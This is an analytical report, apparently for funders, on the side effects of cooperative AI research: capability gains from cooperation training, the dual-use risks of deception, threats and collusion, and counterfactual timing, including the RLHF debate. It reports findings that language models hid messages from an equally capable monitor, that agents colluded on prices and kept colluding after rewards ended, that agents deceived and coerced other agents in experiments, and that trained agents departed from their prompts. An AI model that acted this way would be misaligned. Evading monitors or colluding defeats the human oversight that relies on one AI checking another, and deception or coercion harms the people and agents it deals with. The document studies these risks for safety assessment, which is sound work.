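Few studies have trained language models to cooperate and also reported results on general benchmarks. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a large improvement in cooperation and no detectable gain in capability. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed results with a cooperative card game. The table compares these studies with *MARSHAL*, which included a model trained only on a cooperative game, and with Liu and colleagues' work on competitive games.

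| Study | Starting model | Practice | General test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsing and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Arguing for cooperation | Programming (HumanEval) | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hanabi | Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hanabi | Events in very long texts (EventQA) | 37.2% | 43.6% |
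| *MARSHAL* | Qwen3-4B | Mini Hanabi | Average of seven | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Three competitive games | Average of eight | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Three competitive games | Average of eight | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Hsing and colleagues come closest to the design described above. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams, each with five members who discuss every move and then vote. A larger model, Kimi-K2, played thousands of games, and the researchers kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave the good of everyone as its reason. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those examples. In scenarios left out of training, adding one trained agent to four ordinary teammates raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds. A team of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6% of rounds. Five control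 agents, fine-tuned the same way on general reasoning problems, cooperated in 31%, so the increase came from the content of the examples.

There is less evidence on capability. The researchers compared the trained model with the original on two benchmarks, but they don't report results for the control. On HumanEval, each model solved 83 of 164 problems, including 13 that the other missed. The formula above gives an interval of about six points either way, so a gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

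On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models differed by one question in 1,319. This comparison is more precise, but GSM8K may be too easy to show a gain. In *MARSHAL*, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 94.6% on it both before and after training on all three games, although its scores on several other benchmarks changed.

The training most likely improved persuasion, which neither benchmark covers. When the researchers let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. Another useful test would be whether the model still follows instructions. In a trading simulation, the prompts told every agent to be an exploiter, yet the trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained ones 21.6%. Departing from the prompt helped the trained agents, and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained ones. But a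 user might not always want a model to override its instructions.

Ramesh and colleagues used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. All players share one score, so nobody gains at a partner's expense. They collected moves from games played by o3, had another language model rate the options, and used about 6,000 of these examples to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model's Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points out of 25. It also won more often at a game it hadn't been trained on, in which ten agents must guess numbers that add up to a hidden target (73.0% versus 61.0%, and 71.5% versus 60.5% in a repeat).

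The mathematics score barely changed. Over ten attempts at each of the AIME's 30 problems, the model gave about 150 correct answers instead of 146. Its average score for following instructions rose by 0.6 points, well within the reported error. On EventQA, the gain grew with the length of the text, from 1.6 points on the shortest version to 6.4 on the longest. This fits what the model practised, since some of the training games required it to keep its own record of how the cards had changed. Keeping track of a long text is useful for many tasks that involve no partner, so the gain is a capabilities externality, although the researchers present it as a benefit. Without a control, we can't tell whether the gain required a cooperative game.

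The average gain of 1.3 points from Mini Hanabi in *MARSHAL* looks less reliable because nearly all of it came from AQUA, a set of algebra problems, where the score rose from 39.8% to 48.0%. The other six benchmarks gained less than 0.2 points on average. The original model had scored 80.7% on AQUA when it debated other copies of itself, so its score of 39.8% when working alone may have had more to do with how the researchers ran the test than with weak algebra.

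The average score rose from 79.1% to 81.5% when the Mini Hanabi model was put into AutoGen, a system in which several copies work together. One might expect cooperation training to have this kind of group effect, but six extra correct answers on two short mathematics contests account for the whole increase, because a simple average gives a 30-problem contest as much weight as a test with over a thousand questions. The score on GPQA, a science test, fell by 2.5 points. These results are weak evidence of a real benefit to groups, though they don't rule one out.

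The gain Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B-Base is much harder to dismiss. Scores rose on all eight benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the score went from 47.2% to 58.5%. The researchers also trained a copy to imitate 25,000 expert games instead of playing games itself. That copy averaged 39.7%, so exposure to good play may explain about half the improvement.

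The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base, a raw model like the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, gained 10.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, gained 2.0, and a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4. Games may teach a raw model habits that developers would teach it anyway, such as working through cases one at a time. A project that reports only its effect on a raw model may therefore overstate how much the method would add to a finished product. Teams should test at least one model that has already had extensive reasoning training.

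Whether the games raised or lowered general performance also depended on a detail of the learning algorithm that has nothing to do with cooperation. The two players in a game can have different chances of winning, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that player's role. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its general performance fell from 44% to 40%.

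The studies don't support a single figure for the externality of cooperation training. The clear gain came from competitive games and raw models, while the cooperative projects had small or uncertain effects. But no study trained the same model on both kinds of game with enough runs and questions to compare them precisely. *MARSHAL* came closest. When it trained models on one game each, they averaged 63.5% after noughts and crosses, 61.4% after poker and 62.1% after the cooperative game Mini Hanabi. These scores give no reason to think that cooperative games have smaller side effects.

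### What the test misses

A before-and-after test covers only the model that the team trained, not what others later build at larger scale from the team's ideas, code or training environment. Liu and colleagues released their code in June 2025. By October, *MARSHAL* was using their method as its main point of comparison, and in April 2026 *Stratagem* used a modified form of game training and reported gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Liu and colleagues thank the Cooperative AI Foundation for its support, so this example is directly relevant to funders of cooperation research.

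Projects aimed directly at cooperation also produce reusable material. Ramesh and colleagues published their datasets, code and trained models, and suggested that others train their model further through self-play. Piche and colleagues released their code along with a new negotiation game, in which two players with private information exchange messages and then divide coins. A company could train much larger models on that game and reward them only for their own winnings.

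Reuse doesn't always make the effect larger. A method that helps a small raw model may do little for a leading one, as the 1.4-point gain for the DeepSeek model suggests. Comparing two copies of a model can't show whether other developers would have found the same method without the project.

Researchers can test part of this risk themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika worded their second step broadly, advising researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities". Unchanged benchmark scores in a finished model don't fully answer that question, because the model's designers weren't trying to raise them. A team could also ask a colleague to use its environment to improve general benchmark scores as much as possible within a fixed computing budget. The result would still depend on the colleague's skill and budget, and a large developer would have a far larger budget.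 But a substantial gain from a week's work would be a good reason to reconsider releasing the environment.

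## Could the same skill serve collusion, deception or coercion?

A project can do harm without changing any general benchmark score. Suppose a team develops a way for two delivery companies' agents to make binding agreements. The agents are no better at mathematics or programming, but they can now agree to share half-empty lorries, or to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Researchers call a capability dual-use if it helps agents cooperate but also helps them deceive, coerce or do other harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants cooperative capabilities to advance faster than dual-use ones. Tests of mathematics or science can't detect this harm, because it depends on how agents use the capability and on whom.

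### Understanding others and deceiving them

An agent that knows its partner is short of firewood can offer firewood in exchange for food, a trade that benefits both. It can also pretend to need the firewood and demand more food for it. Both moves depend on knowing what the partner wants, but the lie also depends on knowing what the partner believes and what it can't check.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 argument that deceiving someone means making their false belief a step in one's own plan. An agent can't do that deliberately unless it understands that others can be wrong. The same review reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that an older GPT-3 model failed at even in simple scenarios, though it is unclear whether size, data or training methods made the difference. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) cites work in which a better understanding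 of people's mental states improved coordination and also raised the risk of manipulation.

The same understanding also helps the potential victim. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent learning to communicate with partly opposed partners must learn both to send messages that others will believe and to judge which messages to believe. If buyers and sellers improve equally, lies may succeed no more often than before. The danger is greater when only one side improves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that differences in model size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another.

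### One device for promises and threats

An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out would be impossible or costly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the devices that can enforce commitments. The prisoner's dilemma shows why they are valuable. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
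|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and their payoffs total 2. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, B does. B then gets 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, so it cooperates and the total rises to 6.

But A can use the same device to bind itself to a threat. A tells B to pay 3 or lose 4, although A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. Without the device, B could ignore the threat, because A would only hurt itself by carrying it out after B refused. With the device, B knows that A will carry it out, so B is better off paying 3 than losing 4.

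| Situation | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments, both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional promise, both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A then makes its threat and B pays | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A then makes its threat and B refuses | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The payment moves 3 from B to A and adds nothing to the total. B ends up with 0, which is less than it had before anyone could commit. If B refuses, carrying out the threat destroys 5, and the pair do worse than they would with no device.

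Threats can be profitable even if they often fail. If B refuses with probability $q$, A's average gain from making the threat is

$$3(1-q) - q = 3 - 4q$$

which is positive as long as $q$ is below 75%. When B refuses half the time, A gains 1 on average and B loses 3.5, so each threat destroys an average of 2.5.

AI agents already make conditional threats, though not very successfully. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time. At that rate, A in the example would roughly break even. The models' threats were not binding, and GPT-5.2 often failed to act on them. Opponents noticed this when judging whether to believe a threat. But Claude, which acted more consistently with its words, was hardly more successful (29% against 27%).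 Claude made only 34 threats, too few to rule out a real benefit from credibility.

B could defend itself by committing never to pay. If A learns of this in time, making the threat would gain A nothing and lower its payoff by 1. But if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, A must carry out the threat and B can't avoid it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the danger of such "commitment races", and of commitments that nobody can stop. Its historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A system like this deters because it is hard to override, which also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

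Extortion can depend on a promise, so allowing promises and forbidding threats isn't enough to prevent it. Victims of ransomware, for example, are more likely to pay if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring their data.

Letting agents inspect one another creates a similar problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes theoretical work in which agents able to simulate each other, at a cost, could cooperate when distrust was the only obstacle. In other situations, simulation made new threats possible and left the agents worse off.

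### Private channels and secret agreements

Two firms' agents may need a private channel to compare costs before making a joint bid for a contract. The same channel would let them agree that one will bid high so that the other wins. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation at the expense of others. For AI systems, the paper also includes cases where the agents have no conflict to overcome but work together towards something that people don't want.

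Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to prevent collusion. The report describes a 2024 experiment in which language models hid messages inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, without being trained to do so. Collusion is a particular concern for AI safety because many proposals for controlling advanced systems use one AI to check another, and fail if the two collude.

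Agents may not need a private channel to collude. Sellers can keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other's public prices, which economists call tacit collusion. The report cites a study which found that after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to new situations. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers refined the prompts of pricing agents over several rounds. The agents learned to collude stably and kept colluding in test markets with different patterns of demand. The researchers infer that the agents had discovered general principles of coordination, which researchers would also want a cooperation project to teach.

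Two studies of collusion between AI agents tried different remedies, so their differing results don't contradict each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that tacit price collusion was sensitive to a plain instruction to avoid it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had started colluding for a reward mostly carried on after the reward ended. Penalties did not reliably stop them, but wiping both agents' memories did in every case. The persistence in *Sticky Collusion* is awkward for cooperation research because a partner that keeps to an arrangement after the immediate incentive has gone is normally a good partner.

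To detect collusion, an assessor needs to know what the agents should have achieved. *Colosseum* (2026) therefore states the group's intended objective and measures how far the agents' actions fall short of it. It examines actions as well as messages, since agents may discuss a secret plan without carrying it out, or collude without openly discussing it.

### Measuring coercive skill

The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project on AI coercion in 2025 and 2026. The project aims to find practical ways to measure coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different capability levels. Hatz has since co-written *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which measures coercion between AI agents, although its acknowledgements don't mention the grant.

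Smith, Guo and colleagues instructed one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without such instructions. For coercion, they gave the agent tools that imposed penalties within the simulation, to make its threats credible. In three of the five settings, the target had to approve or reject a request. Deception increased approvals the most, while coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect. When targets rejected a request after a threat, they usually named the threat and said it did not affect their decision.

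Another setting is closer to ordinary cooperation. Two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users, and an assistant that negotiated fairly got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. The other methods were much more successful, but they often ended with no meeting at all:

| Method | Got the preferred time | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
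| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion nearly always ended in victory or breakdown, like the threat in the worked example. Its breakdown rate in the table may be too high, because these runs stopped after eight turns, whereas the others could last for twelve. Deception did better on both measures, so a project that teaches agents to understand others may deserve at least as much scrutiny as one that teaches them to make commitments.

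The methods overlapped, though. In the three approval settings, 42% of the coercion runs also contained a false claim. The results therefore show the effect of telling an agent to coerce, which may include some deception.

Models also differ in how willing they are to coerce. The Claude models almost never made threats in the approval settings, even when instructed to, while several other models did so in nearly every run. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested whether a manager AI would make threats without being asked when a subordinate AI refused a task. Anthropic's models neither made threats nor lied about the result, and the study found a clear split between developers. A model with a low coercion score may therefore be able to coerce but unwilling, and further training by someone else could make it willing.

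Neither study examined whether cooperation training makes an agent better at coercion, which a funder would most like to know. A team could test this by giving the scheduling task to its cooperation-trained model and a control model. If the cooperation-trained model got its preferred outcome more often when told to deceive or threaten, the training would have a harmful side effect even if both models were equally good at mathematics.

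### Tendencies that don't help colluders

The 2022 forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote warns researchers against "collusion externalities", which are increases in agents' ability to cooperate secretly against others, caused by research meant to improve cooperation. The post recommends avoiding methods that have collusion as a kind of mirror image and argues that some cooperative tendencies don't have this problem.

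The post favours traits that help cooperation more than collusion. One is a tendency to help strangers. Its opposite, a tendency to harm strangers, is no use to colluders, who need loyalty to particular partners. Another is openness, because cooperation benefits from a large group that newcomers can join, whereas collusion depends on a fixed membership. The post also favours honesty, since collusion often relies on secrecy and lies.

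The post then lists, without endorsing it, the criticism that cooperation is "too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing". It doesn't develop this objection, but there is a good argument for it. Members of a cartel have to trust one another, keep their promises and report their sales truthfully. They differ from other successful partners mainly in how they treat outsiders. Training an agent to be honest will therefore discourage collusion only if the agent is also honest with customers and supervisors.

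The other tendencies also have limits. Openness does little to prevent tacit collusion, which can happen entirely through public prices. An agent that likes to help strangers might help another agent hide a mistake from its supervisor. And an agent that ignores instructions to exploit others, like those Hsing and colleagues trained, might also avoid undercutting a rival seller.

Many useful forms of cooperation harm no one, so the criticism doesn't justify abandoning cooperation research. But it means a project can't assume it is safe just because it trains a disposition rather than a skill. The team should say whom the agent will cooperate with, and test how it behaves when its partner's interests conflict with those of people outside the conversation.

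### Designs that favour cooperation over coercion

Dispositions are little help with commitment devices, because whoever controls the device decides how to use it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring several parties' agreement, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party can make alone. The worked example supports this. If the device worked only when both agents signed, they would both sign an agreement to cooperate, which gives each 3 instead of 1. B would have no reason to sign A's threat, so the pair would keep the whole gain of 4 without extortion. But two sellers would also sign an agreement to fix prices, because the customers who lose by it don't have to sign.

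Communication may favour cooperation when messages are free to send and don't bind the sender, since an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies an agent's observations could make it easier to be honest without making it easier to lie.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* develops this approach for AI agents. It proposes giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can check its reputation. An extortionist could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but only by repeatedly accepting the losses this causes it and escaping punishment. The report also recommends commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change, and keeping humans involved where the stakes are high. It acknowledges that researchers generally can't fully separate the beneficial uses from the harmful ones.

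A more technical option is the safe Pareto improvement, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes as a restriction on commitments that is guaranteed not to harm any party. The guarantee is attractive, but it covers only the parties to the interaction, so an assessor would still have to consider the effects on everyone else.

### Is better cooperation good on the whole?

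When Dafoe and colleagues proposed the field of cooperative AI in 2020, they warned that better cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when cryptocurrencies and reputation systems help criminals trade. They also doubted that researchers could fully separate cooperation from coercion. A contract works partly because each side accepts punishment for breaking it, and groups often learn to cooperate by competing with other groups.

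They nevertheless hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial overall. They argued in part that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. They acknowledged that this depends on the circumstances, since a price-fixing agreement between two companies, for example, can harm thousands of customers.

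Dafoe and colleagues also argue that improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard may remain evenly matched, while improvements in cooperative skill add up. In the worked example, this holds if A and B can both make the threat and both pay, because the two payments of 3 cancel out. If both refuse, each loses 4 to the other's threat and 1 carrying out its own, so together they lose 10. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence usually prevents such outcomes, and that nuclear weapons have made leaders more cautious. That is reassuring only if nobody misjudges an opponent or acts on a false alarm.

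They argue that, historically, larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have been more effective than smaller, parasitic ones. This is weaker evidence about welfare, because a state can become large and effective by conquering its neighbours.

The hypothesis is plausible for skills that spread widely, but the skills developed in a single project may not. If only one company gets a better negotiating agent, the people it negotiates with don't become equally better at protecting themselves.

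### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can examine these risks under the red-teaming question of the x-risk sheet, which isn't limited to general capabilities. It helps to ask who gains from the skill, who is excluded, and whether the skill works without the other party's consent. The answers differ considerably between the skills discussed here:

| Skill or device | Who gains | Who might be excluded | Does it work without consent? |
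|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what others believe | The agent with the skill, and often its partner | Partners that can't check its claims | Yes |
| Binding oneself alone | The agent with the device, and its partner if it makes a promise | The target of a threat | Yes |
| A contract that all parties sign | Everyone who signs | Customers and competitors | No, but outsiders have no say |
| A private channel | The agents that use it | Rivals, customers and supervisors | Yes, outsiders may not know it exists |

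The question about consent is the best one for identifying coercion, because B would never have agreed to let A make its threat. But consent is poor protection against deception, since the victim may agree because of a lie, and it gives outsiders no protection against collusion. For a contract or a private channel, the assessor should therefore focus on who is excluded and whether those people could find out about the agreement and challenge it.

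## Would the capability gain have happened anyway?

A project's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For capabilities, that is mostly a difference in timing. Suppose a cooperation project's training method adds two points to a model's planning score in a before-and-after test. The project brought that gain forward by only a month if another laboratory would have published the same method a month later, but it may have brought it forward by years if nobody else was looking for the method.

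### Size, adoption and timing

A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{counterfactual effect} = g \times a \times t$$

Here $g$ is the capability gain for a developer that uses the method, $a$ is the share of developers that adopt it, and $t$ is how much earlier they get the gain because of the project. Suppose a team publishes a way to train agents to keep track of what their partners know. The method adds 2 points to a planning score, 30% of leading developers adopt it, and they would have had it six months later without the project. The effect is 2 × 0.3 × 6, or 3.6 point-months, which is the same as giving every leading developer one extra point for 3.6 months.

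The team is unsure of all three numbers. The table shows how much the answer changes when one number varies and the other two stay at the team's best guess.

| Quantity | Best guess | Plausible range | Effect across that range (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 points | 1 to 4 points | 1.8 to 7.2 |
| Adoption | 30% | 20% to 45% | 2.4 to 5.4 |
| Time brought forward | 6 months | 1 to 36 months | 0.6 to 21.6 |

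The team can narrow the range for the gain by running more tests, and it can estimate adoption from the uptake of similar methods. Timing is harder to estimate because, once the team has published, nobody can observe when someone else would have found the method.

Because the quantities multiply, their uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent and the team is equally confident in each range, the ratio $R$ between the top and bottom of the combined range is given by

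$$\ln R = \sqrt{(\ln 4)^2 + (\ln 2.25)^2 + (\ln 36)^2} \approx 3.93$$

so $R$ is about 51. Timing supplies 83% of the sum under the square root. If the team measured the capability gain perfectly, $R$ would fall only to 39. If it could instead narrow the timing to a factor of six, $R$ would fall to 11. A team that has already run a decent set of benchmarks would therefore learn more by finding out who else is working on the same method.

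The errors probably aren't independent, though. A method that every developer would adopt is usually one that many people are already looking for, so wide adoption tends to go with a short lead. This makes the most extreme results less likely than the formula implies. The formula also ignores compounding, so it can understate the effect of a gain that speeds up AI research and brings later gains forward. If nobody else would ever have found the method, $t$ has no natural limit, so an assessor has to pick a cut-off, such as the date when newer methods are likely to replace it.

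### What follows from a crowded field

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to consider how neglected a problem is, because one more person can expect to achieve less on a crowded problem. They wrote in 2022 that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected". Safety researchers therefore don't need to add to them and can do more good elsewhere.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano argues that if a deliberate contribution to a crowded field achieves little, an accidental one should do little harm. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He expects safety research to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and work in a field where extra effort brings diminishing returns.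 He accepts that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

The two arguments are compatible, because Hendrycks and Mazeika's is about where researchers should direct their effort and Christiano's is about how much they should worry about side effects. The weak point in calling a small project's externality negligible is that its benefit is small too. Suppose a project contributes one ten-thousandth of a year's progress in capabilities and one ten-thousandth of the work needed to make AI systems cooperate safely. A funder who rounds the capability effect down to zero should round the benefit down too. Otherwise, the funder has to compare the two.

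Some researchers still want to advance capabilities so that they can study future problems, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would leave that to the rest of the field. A 2022 forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote takes the same approach to a problem close to cooperation. When an agent splits a goal into parts and delegates them to other agents, the parts can distort the original goal, and the agents may then pursue the parts even when this undermines the original goal. According to the post, research on this problem would have to wait until capabilities had advanced further, but it did not suggest that safety researchers should advance them.

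Christiano gives reasons not to avoid useful methods now. He thinks it is hard to make progress on advanced safety problems before anyone has built the basic solutions, and that researchers learn more from studying a real system than from predicting how it will fail. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous. He thinks avoiding useful methods could leave people underestimating AI for longer and make later progress faster and more abrupt.

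His experience partly supports waiting. He had expected some follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he concedes he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. In his view, the most compelling argument that the early work achieved little is that researchers could have left the larger models to others and worked in the meantime on methods suited to small ones.

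Waiting for companies to build more capable models has also worked fairly well for cooperation research. Yadav and colleagues discovered o3's tendency not to share information by testing companies' existing models. Researchers who propose building more capable agents instead of waiting for them need to explain why existing agents are insufficient. Their proposals also need more scrutiny than those that would improve capabilities only as a side effect, because the capability gain is part of the plan.

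### The dispute over human feedback

The debate over RLHF is the best-documented case of safety researchers arguing over whether their own work sped up AI. In the usual version of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer. Training then makes the original model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, as a step towards methods for supervising systems that people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

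The first disagreement is over how much RLHF contributed. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations. He attributes ChatGPT's success largely to its conversational design and easy access, and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. Oliver Habryka, his main critic in the comments on the post, attributes at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He argues that RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control over what the model said, and that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

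Two comparisons might have settled this question, but both may be confounded. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, then used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement, but other commenters noted that the two models may also have had different training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

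They also disagreed about timing. Christiano has no doubt that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, and he argues that this became more certain as RLHF became more valuable. Habryka replied that when ChatGPT came out, no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. This is reasonable evidence that the lead was longer than a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it was many years, because other companies had less reason to invest in RLHF before ChatGPT attracted so many users.

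Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but the point about timing applies to the benefits as well. If RLHF would have arrived soon in any case, so would the safety research that depended on it. Habryka recalled people defending their RLHF work partly on the grounds that nobody else was likely to do it. A researcher can't assume that the work sped things up a lot when calculating the benefit and only a little when calculating the side effect, unless different people would otherwise have produced the two.

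Part of the argument over size turned out to be a misunderstanding. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, which Christiano found unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including what large technology companies spend internally. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2–5% on that basis. They then translated their views into time:

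| Cause | Whose estimate | How much sooner advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A lasting 2–5% increase in AI investment | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI and partly because he feared a race between Microsoft and Google. All of these numbers are guesses, though Christiano's "few days" is consistent with his separate guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

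Two well-informed people gave estimates of ChatGPT's effect that differed by a factor of about five, even with hindsight and after a long exchange. A funder judging a proposal before the work has begun should expect to be even less certain.

The largest side effect may have come from training large language models rather than from RLHF itself. Christiano thinks safety researchers' part in that training is the stronger case against them. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, one founder recalls that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. That is probably an overstatement, since another founder immediately adds that they also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take safety seriously. But it means that a safety method can motivate work that advances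 capabilities much more than the method itself does. An assessor should therefore count what a cooperation team has to build before it can test its idea.

### Is cooperation research neglected?

A commenter on the forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote questioned the post's top neglectedness rating for cooperative AI. The commenter cited a paper which noted that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. They also cited a review that divided recent work into four groups. Three of these groups (learning to communicate, learning to cooperate and modelling other agents) overlap heavily with the agenda that Dafoe and colleagues set out.

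Both descriptions can be accurate. A count of papers on a technique includes work on competitive games and on agents that share a single goal. It also doesn't show how many of the researchers wanted to prevent conflict between AI systems with different owners. The post was about research that reduces existential risk, and the commenter asked whether the larger literature helps reduce that risk.

If few people work on cooperative dispositions but thousands work on making groups of agents effective, the safety benefit might have taken years to arrive without the project, while someone else would probably have found the capability gain soon. In the invented example, suppose the project brings the safety benefit forward by three years but the planning gain by only two months. The capability effect then falls from 3.6 to 1.2 point-months, while the safety benefit is still three years earlier.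 This is the most favourable case for a cooperation project, and a team that relies on it should name the other groups it expects to produce the capability gain.

Being far ahead of other researchers can also count against a project. Funders often favour neglected areas because their money makes more difference there, but for the same reason an accidental capability gain may arrive much earlier than it otherwise would have. The timing of the work on RLHF is worth debating because Christiano's team developed it before it had much commercial value.

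Academic papers from 2020 are a poor guide to how crowded the field is now. Leading companies' spending on getting agents to work in teams would be a better guide, but their overall AI budgets can't serve as a proxy for it. The argument over ChatGPT's $10 billion shows that estimates of AI investment depend heavily on what is counted, and spending on teamwork would be even harder to separate out. Wu and colleagues found that teamwork scores closely followed general capability, so spending on general capability may also improve teamwork.

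An assessor can more easily ask who would pay to solve the problem. A company that sells a team of agents directly benefits from stopping copies of its model from withholding information from one another, as o3 did. It would probably work on this even without a charity's grant, so a project on the same problem would bring forward both the benefit and the capability gain by only a little. The company has less reason to make its agent deal fairly with a competitor's agent, or to protect customers who aren't party to an agreement. A project on those problems is more likely to produce a benefit that would otherwise come late or never. Companies already want any planning skills that agents would gain from such a project.

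This reasoning relies on incentives, but companies sometimes neglect things that would make them money. It would be stronger if the team could point to a product, a published method or a job advertisement showing that a company is already working on the capability.

### Six weeks of training and two or three days

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long initial stage of training) for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect the next day. Its modelling suggests that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

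So only about 5–7% of the delay carries through to the date that matters. One reason is that Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland gives higher estimates for "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
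| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress. A 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and slows the research itself.

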